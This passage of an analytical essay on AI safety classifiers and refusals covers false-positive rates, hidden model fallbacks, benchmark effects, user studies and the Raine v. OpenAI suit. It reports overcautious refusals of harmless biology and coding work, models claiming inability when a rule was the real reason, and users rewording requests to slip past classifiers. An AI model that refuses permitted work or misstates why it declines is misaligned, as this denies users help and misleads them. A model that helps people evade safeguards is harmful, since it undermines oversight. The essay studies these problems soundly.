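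The safeguard's visibility also let outsiders count its mistakes. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The system blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions were all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, as well as 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. The system blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

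The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tester chose half of the subjects for being in or near biology and chemistry. The figures for single subjects are also rough, because each subject had only 15 questions. But the test was good enough to show that the classifier reacted to biology in general and not only to dangerous biology. If a hidden fallback had answered the flagged questions, the tester would have received an answer from A to D to all 120 questions and might have noticed nothing.

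Anthropic confirmed the explanation in August. It had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because otherwise it would have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work with both beneficial and dangerous uses).

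If so, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer, close to the 84% of flags that are mistakes in the illustrative example. It also means that a visible classifier became far more precise within two months of launch, so the broad margin that visibility seems to require doesn't have to be permanent.

Progress has been less even in cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks, and it expected to keep blocking some harmless requests.

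Frontier AI development, the category at the centre of the dispute, is harder to assess because Anthropic has published no false-positive rate for it, before or after the change. By September 2026, however, the company listed it among the three categories with the lowest rates, along with biology and distillation. This weakens the claim that a visible safeguard must produce many false positives, although Anthropic may have needed the months after the change to get the rate that low.

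Whether a flag is a false positive also depends on what the operator intends to block. Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only when it falls on material the company doesn't intend to block. A professional virologist whose legitimate work falls within the dual-use area still loses access to Fable 5, but Anthropic counts that flag as correct.

### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic's charges for some refusals are another deterrent to probing. Around the start of June 2026, the company stopped charging for refusals that arrived before the model had written anything, according to its *Claude Platform*. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that it resumed charging on 24 September for refusals related to biology, frontier AI development and distillation.

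A refused message costs the normal input price, which for Fable 5 was $10 per million tokens at launch. At that price, a refused message of 400 tokens costs less than half a cent and a thousand of them cost $4, which a laboratory or even a determined hobbyist could easily afford. The price matters more in long agent sessions. A refused request with 200,000 tokens of history costs about $2, so a thousand would cost $2,000 before any discount for repeated text.

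A developer whose harmless request triggers one of these classifiers late in a long session pays for both the refusal and the fallback model's answer. Anthropic can limit the refusal charge to categories where the classifiers make few mistakes only because it has some idea of their error rates. Under the original hidden design, customers would presumably have paid full price for the weakened answers.

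Other measures probably do more than the price to hinder evasion. Refused requests count towards the limit on how much a customer can send. Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, which thezvi thinks could make malicious use easier to recognise. Since October, developers have been able to tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request, so the company can restrict or ban one person without affecting the developer's other customers.

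These measures target the person probing the system, whereas secrecy withholds the same information from everyone, including the 4,995 people in the example who did nothing wrong. An attacker with many accounts can get around the limits on each account, so operators still need a robust classifier.

### What hidden limits do to benchmarks and research

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a benchmark for comparing models on 89 coding tasks, which they carry out by typing commands. Anthropic ran it on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%.

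The company also reported that 20.9% of the Fable 5 trials had triggered a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task, so readers know where to look for the cause of the gap. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on its own. If the trials that fell back had been typical, combining the two models' scores in those proportions would give about 86.9%. The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Perhaps the tasks that triggered the classifier were harder than average, or Opus 4.8 did worse when it took over a partly finished task. Some of the difference may be chance.

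If the fallback were hidden, readers could not reason this way. They would see two versions of one model score 3.7 points apart with no visible cause, and might attribute the gap to noise. That mistake would be easy to make on this benchmark, because Anthropic and the benchmark's maintainer got results two points apart when each ran GPT-5.5 with the same software and settings.

The effect also varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, the two versions scored 80.3% and 80%. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%, but Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 because its cybersecurity classifiers block that kind of task. If that limit had been hidden, a tester would have recorded a very low score and concluded that the model was bad at the task.

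Even with visible safeguards, published scores can mislead people who don't read the notes. Interconnects warned at the launch that the public would not get some of the headline scores, because the filters would send some prompts to Opus 4.8. Several rows of Anthropic's main table give a score for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. According to a note beneath the table, the Fable 5 scores include the effect of this fallback.

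Hidden limits would do the most harm where the model is a research tool. Suppose a university group asks Fable 5 to write code for two methods of training a language model, then compares the results. If only one of the requests triggers a hidden limit, that method gets worse code and performs worse in the comparison. The group would publish a false result, and checking its own work would not reveal the reason. This could happen to people Anthropic never meant to restrict, since it acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the category.

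Secretly weakening a model could also distort safety research. Outside groups test how much AI models can speed up the development of AI, which is the risk that led Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. A group with only public access would have tested the weakened version on the tasks where it was weakened, and could have understated the risk in its report.

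## How users react to refusals and hidden interventions

Nearly all research on how people react to AI safeguards concerns visible refusals. People who don't notice a hidden intervention can rate only the reply they got. Evidence about hidden interventions comes mainly from social media and from two episodes in which OpenAI's customers discovered that a different model was answering them.

### How people rate a single reply

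In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to judge eight replies each, for a total of 3,840 judgments. Participants read a neutral question and a motive for asking it. For example, someone asking how to prevent network intrusions might be protecting a company or planning to break into one. Participants then read a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance and rated it on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives average ratings calculated from the study's regression results.

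| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Seemed transparent | Would use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and a partial answer by 1.11. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend partial answers as the best way to decline.

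However, the researchers told GPT-4o to make these replies look cooperative but be deliberately vague, with no hint of a refusal, whereas OpenAI recommends partial answers that tell the user something is missing. Participants still rated this hidden degradation slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. They rated how transparent the chatbot seemed immediately after each reply, and they had no real task in which a vague answer could cause problems, so the result shows how people react to hidden degradation before they discover it.

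Zheng and colleagues found that the user's motive made little difference overall. They also report that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals than people with an innocent one, but their figures suggest the reverse for flat refusals. The study also counted every refusal of an innocent request as a mismatch between motive and reply, and the regression has a separate term for that mismatch. Adding the terms together puts satisfaction with a flat refusal about 0.7 points lower for people with an innocent motive. If this is right, wrongly refusing an innocent request annoys people more than correctly refusing a harmful one.

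Participants in that study were role-playing, whereas Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used the choices of people who had asked their own questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors send a message to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch trained a classifier to sort the replies in 49,938 of these comparisons. It separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or decency, from technical refusals, which cite missing information or abilities. It also identified disclaimers, in which the model states a concern or limitation but still attempts the task.

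| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowered it by 21, after controlling for the competing models and the length and relevance of their replies.

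Voters were slightly more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the message and 7% when it did not. The rate reached 15% for requests about illegal activity. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to messages that the tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals were probably false positives, though the tool reflects only one company's definition of harm.

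A vote in the Arena measures which of two replies someone prefers. Refusals are at a disadvantage because the reply beside them often gives the answer they withhold. Someone who wants help with a crime will also vote for the model that gives it. The votes therefore can't show whether a refusal was right, or whether the voter trusted the model less afterwards.

The disclaimer results are the most useful for judging how users react to openness. An ethical disclaimer tells the user about a concern just as a refusal does, yet disclaimers won 27% of comparisons with ordinary answers, while refusals won 4%. The requests that drew disclaimers may have been milder, but the gap suggests that people mostly dislike going without help and mind hearing about the concern much less.

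Because technical refusals did better in these votes, a company that trained its models on such votes could teach them to say they were unable to do something when the real reason was a rule. Some older Claude models gave this kind of excuse when they said they could not draw a bomb.

### Which parts of the wording matter

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a way to compare refusals by their wording. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which declined in 77% of the 3,200 replies. For each refusal, they recorded the reason given, how direct the wording was, and what came with it, such as an apology or an alternative.

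In 70% of the refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. In 6% it was the system's own rules, and in 1% it was that the model lacked the ability. The other 23% gave no reason. About nine in ten refusals were explicit. In the rest, the user had to infer that the model had refused, sometimes because it had done something else without notice.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%. Models proposed an alternative in 55% of refusals and supplied an alternative in 39%.

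Li and colleagues worry that moral judgments shame or provoke people, but they studied only the models' words and not anyone's reaction. The other two studies cover some of these features:

- **Giving a reason.** In Zheng and colleagues' study, adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency rating by about 1.5 points and satisfaction by about 0.8.
- **Offering something else.** Redirection satisfied people about as well as a reason did, but it seemed less transparent.
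- **Saying more.** Pasch found that an ethical refusal one standard deviation longer than another (a large difference for such short replies) won 9 percentage points more often.
- **Mentioning the request.** Refusals whose wording was closer to the user's message also did better, but by only 1.6 points for the same size of difference.

Longer refusals tend to contain reasons and alternatives, so people may like those rather than the length itself. None of these studies isolates the effect of an apology or of moral disapproval. Pasch's finding that ethical refusals did worse than technical ones fits the idea that people resent being lectured, but the two kinds of refusal also answered different requests.

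A sympathetic refusal can also imply a judgment of the user. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional if the user was thinking about harming others. Li and colleagues' method classifies this as empathy, though they note that it also implies something is wrong with the user. A crime writer asking the same question would probably find it more insulting than a plain refusal.

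### What users write after a refusal

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what users wrote after a chatbot's reply, rather than how people rate refusals when asked. They examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. The pairs come from one collection of publicly shared chats and one of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to take part in research.

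Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort users' messages by whether they checked, challenged or accepted the reply. Asking for a source or writing "Are you sure?" counted as checking, disputing the reply or offering a correction counted as challenging, and simply carrying on counted as accepting. They excluded messages that didn't respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs of replies and user messages. Users checked or challenged the reply in 28.7% of these pairs.

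After a reply containing a refusal, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.83 times as high as after other replies, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 2.09 times as high. For example, if users challenged other replies once for every four times they accepted them, they would challenge replies with a refusal about twice for every four acceptances. In conversations that began with a search for information, the ratio of challenging to accepting was 2.93 times as high after a refusal. These comparisons adjust for the topic, the model, and the reply's length and position in the conversation.

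These results don't show that the refusals caused the challenges, because people who ask about contentious subjects may argue more whatever the chatbot writes. Only 2,159 of the pairs contained a refusal, and the method found them by searching for typical phrases. It also can't count people who closed the window instead of replying. A challenge doesn't necessarily indicate a loss of trust, since the user may be correcting a false positive, which an operator should want.

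Biswas and Lin also examined whether one challenge leads to another. A user who had just challenged a reply was 24.6 percentage points more likely to challenge the next one than a user who had just accepted a reply. But when the researchers shuffled the order of exchanges within each conversation, a gap of 18.3 points remained. Most of the gap therefore arises because users challenge replies more often throughout some conversations, and a single challenge has relatively little effect on whether they challenge later replies. This analysis covered all challenges, not just those about refusals.

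### Satisfaction with a reply and trust in the system

Someone can dislike a refusal and still trust the system that gave it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both reactions in the same people in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of 599 participants read a system's responses to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, the system refused none, two or four of the questions. Half of the answers it gave were false. Some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, such as that the system had found conflicting information.

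People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. When the system refused two questions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it refused four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to rule out chance.

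At the end, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy and whether they intended to use it. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, except that people with a strong preference for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

This is the closest any of the four studies comes to measuring trust, and it is somewhat reassuring for operators whose systems refuse openly. But the median participant finished in under 17 minutes. Every group also saw many false answers, which may have affected the overall rating more than a few refusals could. And in these refusals the system said it didn't know the answer, whereas a safety refusal can imply that the user has done something wrong.

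When a system refused some questions, participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a system that answered everything, so they did not take its refusals as a sign of care. That might change over months, as people learn which systems admit their limits, but none of these studies followed anyone for that long.

### Removed posts, with and without explanations

Social media research fills part of the gap, because platforms have long removed posts both with and without an explanation. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for chatbots. However, the study did not assign explanations at random,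 so communities that explain removals may differ in other ways.

*Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason and 29% expressed frustration. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

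Users who get no explanation make up their own. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) surveyed users of platforms where their content or accounts had been restricted. Some concluded that other users had reported them, while others suspected political bias. Users can go on believing such theories after a platform officially denies them. *Shadowbanning Is Not a Thing* (Cotter, 2023), based on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers, argues that when a platform denies a practice users believe they have seen, the denial can make them doubt what they know. These users can't easily prove anything, because the platform has all the records.

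Both open and hidden rules can lead people to adopt coded language. Instagram openly blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues examined 2.5 million posts and found that users switched to misspelled versions of the tags, which grew more elaborate over time. Communities that used these versions were 15% to 30% more active, and their posts contained more material about self-harm. This supports the argument that people learn how to get around a rule when they can see it.

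But people also invent codes for rules they can't see. Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023). The creators changed words they expected the platform's software to penalize, such as writing "le$bean" for "lesbian". They were guessing at the rules, so some may have disguised words that were acceptable. Hiding a rule can therefore lead people who never broke it to use coded language.

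### What may not carry over to private chats

The author of a removed post loses an audience, while a chatbot user whose message is blocked loses an answer that they may need immediately and can often get by rewording the request. This makes the Reddit findings hard to apply to chatbots. Reddit users who later have fewer posts removed could have learned the rule, but chatbot users who are later flagged less often might have found wording that the classifier misses.

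In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha found that Reddit users became more active after seeing public moderation explanations addressed to others. Other users don't see a private refusal from a chat system unless someone posts a screenshot.

Coded language should also work differently in chats than on TikTok. On TikTok, a code has to be obscure enough to fool the software but familiar enough for followers to understand. A chat message goes only to a model, which often correctly interprets slang and misspellings that a simple filter would miss. Users can test a new spelling within seconds, and nobody else has to learn it. People may also use social media euphemisms in chats out of habit, which could make their messages harder to classify.

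Chatbot users probably feel the same need as forum users to explain a puzzling event. Forum users can compare experiences or log out to see whether a post is still visible. Chatbot users learn less from comparing replies, because replies vary even when nobody has intervened. But when many users of one product notice a change at the same time, they can investigate together.

### How ChatGPT users discovered the safety router

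In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send conversations showing signs of "acute distress" to models better suited to handle them. A router is software that chooses which model answers a message. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a reconstruction by a user called lex-au, reports that an investigation posted on X on 27 September used technical data from ChatGPT to show that the system was sending messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. OpenAI had not documented any model of that name.

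Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety router, which might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router judged each message separately, and any switch was temporary. The Decoder pointed out that this covered a much wider set of conversations than the cases of acute distress in the original announcement.

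ChatGPT did not notify users when it switched models. Turley said that it would name the active model "when asked", but users are unlikely to ask unless they already suspect a switch. The answer might also be misleading, because the router chooses a model for each message. A neutral question such as "Which model are you?" could go to the usual model, which would name itself rather than the model that wrote the puzzling reply.

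Many subscribers were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model selection menu "basically UI theater". Users could not turn the router off. Some assumed the replacement model was inferior, although OpenAI said it was designed to take extra care. Because individual replies did not have a model label, users could not easily compare the two.

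Users complained about being switched to another model as well as about the secrecy. Many of them were attached to GPT-4o and had already demanded it back when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. Labeling the switch would not have satisfied someone who objected to losing GPT-4o in the middle of an emotional conversation. OpenAI kept the router and gave itself 120 days to improve it.

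The episode is a poor measure of how most people felt, because those who didn't notice the switch or were glad of it had little reason to write about it. But users still felt deceived even though the policy had been announced in advance. The announcement described a narrower system than the one they found, and they couldn't tell from it when the router had acted on their own messages.

### How Codex came to notify its users

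OpenAI had a similar problem a few months later with Codex, its tool for programmers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it restricted risky cybersecurity work and set up a programme to give vetted security professionals more access (Fortune, 2026). If OpenAI's checks flagged a customer's activity as suspicious, Codex could pass their requests to the older, less capable GPT-5.2.

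The customer in *Ask HN* (2026) found the model switch in the logs, while others guessed at the reason. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user suspected OpenAI of secretly testing different models on its customers. According to the same thread, OpenAI was planning notices that would link to a page where people could verify their identity and regain access. Developers who connected their own software to the model would get an error message instead of an answer from the older model.

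*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex was showing such a notice by the end of April. The response logs also included the name of the model that had answered. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of a customer's requests to the older model until the customer went through the access programme or the restriction lapsed.

The notices did not stop the false positives. Vaughan points to dozens of reports from programmers whose ordinary work had triggered the checks. But a programmer who sees the notice can report that they were flagged by mistake and knows where to go to get access back. They don't have to wonder whether the model has got worse or the company is running an experiment.

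The Codex notice gives users more information than the ChatGPT router does, and a way to respond. But the two systems serve different purposes. A programmer loses little by learning that a security check has moved them to another model. A notice that appears just after someone describes a painful experience might feel like a rejection, so OpenAI would have to word it much more carefully.

### The experiment that is missing

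No experiment appears to have directly compared silent deletion with open refusal in a chatbot, at least among preprints, where such studies usually appear first. The closest is Zheng and colleagues' test of deliberately vague answers, but in that test the model still read the whole question. With silent deletion, the model would answer a different question from the one the user asked, which people might notice sooner.

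Nahar and colleagues' participants preferred false answers to refusals, so users might also prefer a fluent reply that misses the point to an honest refusal. If researchers asked for ratings straight after each reply, silent deletion could easily score higher than visible refusal, partly because users would notice only the refusal.

Whether users appear to prefer silent deletion to refusal could depend on whether researchers ask them before or after telling them about the deletion. In an invented example, 100 people receive a refusal and rate it 2 out of 5 on average. Another 100 have part of their message silently deleted. Eighty don't notice and rate the reply 4, while the other twenty feel cheated and rate it 1. Silent deletion averages 3.4, even though everyone who noticed it gave a lower rating than the average person who was refused. If the researchers then told the other eighty about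 the deletion, and they also changed their rating to 1, the average would fall to 1.

Silent deletion would also score better on Biswas and Lin's measure, because under their definitions a user who doesn't notice a deletion and carries on has accepted the reply.

A fair test would give people a task whose result matters to them and randomly assign them to a silent deletion, a flat refusal, or a refusal with a reason and an offer of help. The researchers would record satisfaction immediately, then check whether each person got what they needed, from the system or elsewhere. Afterwards, they would reveal the deletions, ask everyone to rate the system again, and see who was still using it a month later. The second rating matters because users may discover a hidden intervention, as users of ChatGPT, Codex and Claude Fable 5 have done.

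## What happens to signs of distress

The student's message at turn three combined a request for a forged doctor's note with a sign of distress. The operator has good reason to refuse the request, but somebody ought to respond to the distress. In other messages, the request is itself the sign of distress. For example, most operators forbid information about ways to end one's life, but a person who asks for it may be in danger.

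Messages that break other rules can also be signs of distress. Someone who describes a fantasy of attacking a classmate may be planning the attack or frightened by the fantasy. Even for child sexual abuse, OpenAI's November 2026 post *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million people. It now has more than a billion, so the same share would be about 1.5 million.

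### Who receives the signal

The next table shows what happens to the student's disclosure under five responses to turn three.

| Response | What the model can do about the disclosure | What the student's own chat history shows |
|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion before the model reads the message | Nothing, because it never receives it | No message, or a message followed by a reply that ignores it |
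| A block with a notice | Nothing, unless the student writes it again | A notice and no answer |
| A flat refusal from the model | Respond at a later turn, if the student continues | The disclosure, followed by "I can't help with that" |
| A redirection | Respond at once | The disclosure, a refusal of the note and an offer of help |
| An ended chat | Nothing further | A closed conversation |

Silent deletion is the worst of these for the student. The classifier may have flagged the message because of the distress. If so, the operator detects that someone is struggling and uses the result only to discard what they wrote.

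None of the five responses brings in another person. The operator has to decide separately to send an alert. Skill Struck's school chatbot sends alerts, and the company encourages educators to assess each flagged message individually. The alert reaches someone who knows the student, but the chatbot does not reply, so a student who writes on a Friday night may wait until Monday for a response.

Losing the disclosure also affects later answers, such as the one about Friday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to interpret later requests in light of earlier signs of distress. In tests of long conversations where the risk gradually became clear, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%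 or from 60% to 90%.

ChatGPT can also carry these signs from one chat to the next. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question as a warning sign without the user knowing why. OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to see or correct the notes.

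With safety summaries, the operator keeps a record of the user's distress after the conversation has ended, which is the opposite of deleting the disclosure. This gives the model more information and reduces the user's privacy.

### How a refusal can end the disclosure

A model that reads the whole message can still respond in a way that stops the person from writing more. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people who use chatbots for mental health support about their experience of refusals, and asked mental health professionals to judge those refusals. The team surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals in the United States in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

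They divide the experience into five phases, which begin before the refusal and continue after it.

| Phase | What users described | What professionals said or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Forming expectations | Coming to see the chatbot as a friend, or as an expert on mental health | Explain the system's limits before people confide in it |
| Triggering the refusal | The chatbot mistaking an innocent remark for a risky one | Ask about the person's needs, and match the response to the level of risk |
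| The wording | Shame, and a sudden change to an impersonal voice | Acknowledge the person's feelings before redirecting them |
| The referral | Generic advice that they already knew or could not use | Refer people anyway, but offer a choice of services |
| The aftermath | Acceptance, lasting hurt or a move to another chatbot | Follow up, because a chatbot cannot repair the relationship as a therapist can |

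One user mentioned to a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which had not happened when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilising, and it made him wonder what the system would do with what he had told it. He had valued the chatbot because he could be honest with it without fear of judgement.

The professionals worried most about people who were already in a bad state. One said someone who felt hopeless would probably read a refusal as "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said just giving a crisis line's number could feel as if the chatbot were hanging up. They still mostly favoured referral, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will react to anything else the model writes.

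Several users had reasons to distrust the referrals. One woman was afraid to call 988, the American suicide and crisis line, because she believed the call could bring police to her door. Tang and colleagues note that crisis lines can trace a caller's location and send the police if they think the danger is imminent. The woman was also upset by advice to take a walk or enjoy nature, because she is disabled.

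Others later changed their minds. One man was furious when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but he came to think it had done the right thing and wished he had listened sooner. He also pointed out that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

The same woman preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones. She had learned to recognise stock phrases in replies that seemed to continue the conversation, and she called these replies "camouflaged". With a blunt refusal, she at least knew that something she had written had triggered the system. This is only one person's view, but it suggests that hiding an intervention doesn't necessarily make it kinder to a vulnerable person.

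The survey results are milder than the interviews. Participants rated the effect of various refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' 3.64. Across both groups, ratings averaged 4.07 for long-term effects and 3.49 for short-term effects, which fits the account of the man who was angry at first and grateful later.

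Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. Participants mostly judged scenarios that the researchers had taken from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe bad experiences than good ones. Participants were also volunteers, and nobody checked whether a refusal had led anyone to seek help or to stop talking about their problems. The study is a good guide to how refusals can go wrong, but not to how often they do.

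### When the chatbot repeats itself

People often try again after a refusal, so the second reply matters too. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, from April 2026, tested five models with simulated users who had done something wrong or were tempted to. The researchers based the users' personalities on 298 existing dialogues and ran each simulated user with every model twice, once with emotions that built up over the conversation and once without.

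They found several ways for a reply to fail. In "refusal looping", a user asks why they should care about stealing from an insured shop, and the chatbot answers twice that it "cannot encourage illegal behavior". In another example, closer to the student's message, a user says that they had no control over their actions because of some pills and asks whether it was their fault. The chatbot replies that illegal behaviour can never be justified, without addressing what the user has just revealed.

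The opposite mistake also counted as a failure. Some chatbots were so sympathetic that they agreed the wrongdoing hardly mattered. Others told the user to seek medical help without answering the question.

GPT-4o, the best of the five models, had at least one such breakdown in 64% of conversations without the emotional build-up and 77% with it. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the figures were 79% and 91%. A language model labeled the breakdowns, and human reviewers judged 92 of 100 sampled labels appropriate.

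The researchers' claim that word-for-word refusals make users escalate or give up is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it because they instructed the simulated users to grow angry around the middle of the conversation and withdraw towards the end, whatever the chatbot wrote. The models are also old, and most of the conversations concerned misconduct, with no suggestion of suicide.

The researchers' advice is still sensible. They want a chat system to follow a refusal with something that keeps the conversation going, such as recognising the user's point of view or suggesting a next step. If the student replied "please, I'm desperate", repeating "I can't help with that" would again fail to acknowledge the distress.

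### What social media platforms do with posts about self-harm

For years, social media companies have had to decide whether to take down posts from people in danger. Internal guidelines that the Guardian published in 2017 show that Facebook let people broadcast self-harm live because it did not want to censor or punish people in distress. During a broadcast, viewers could contact the person or call for help. Moderators were to remove the footage once there was no longer any chance of helping the person.

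Removal can also hurt the people who post. Feuston, Taylor and Piper spent two years observing and interviewing people with eating disorders for *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (2020). They argue that moderation treats some experiences of illness as acceptable and rejects others, which pressures people to conform and further marginalizes those who don't.

The case for removal rests on the possible harm to people who see such posts. In *Effects of Exposure to Self-Harm on Social Media* (2019), Arendt, Scherr and Romer surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts at the second. People already at risk may have come across more of this material, which could explain part of the link. But the concern is serious enough to justify hiding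 a graphic post from strangers.

Deleting the student's message in a private chat protects no one, because no strangers would see it. Deletion also removes the message from its only reader, the chatbot, whereas friends can still contact someone whose post a platform has removed.

The danger in a private chat comes from the model's reply. The model could give a person in crisis the information they need to hurt themselves, or agree with them that their situation is hopeless. An operator can prevent this by checking what the model writes, without deleting what the user wrote.

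### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Keeping a disclosure does little good if nobody acts on it. A central allegation in *Raine v. OpenAI* is that disclosures were kept but nobody acted on them. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of wrongful death, negligence and defective design. OpenAI denies liability.

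The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, according to Tech Policy Press's account of the filing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the complaint alleges the company could have stopped the conversations or passed them to a human reviewer. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm.

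If the figures are right, a person could have read all 23 high-confidence flagged messages in minutes. Across all of ChatGPT's users, though, the number of messages above the same threshold would be very large.

Courthouse News reports that the parents also allege that an image Adam sent on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, even though months of earlier conversation made its meaning clear. An operator that responded only to high scores on single messages would have missed it. This is a reason to judge a message together with the messages before it, which OpenAI says it now does.

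Accounts differ on whether ChatGPT pointed Adam towards help. The law firm Tyson & Mendes, in its summary of the case, writes that the plaintiffs allege it never did. Fortune (2025) reports the allegation differently, saying that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, and that he got around its safety features, according to All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025).

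These accounts could be compatible, apart from the claim that it never happened. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and give dangerous answers in between. If both sides are broadly right, the referrals failed to protect him because the rest of the conversation didn't change.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's guidelines once required its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 the company instructed the models to stay in the conversation instead. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the family wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm methods come up.

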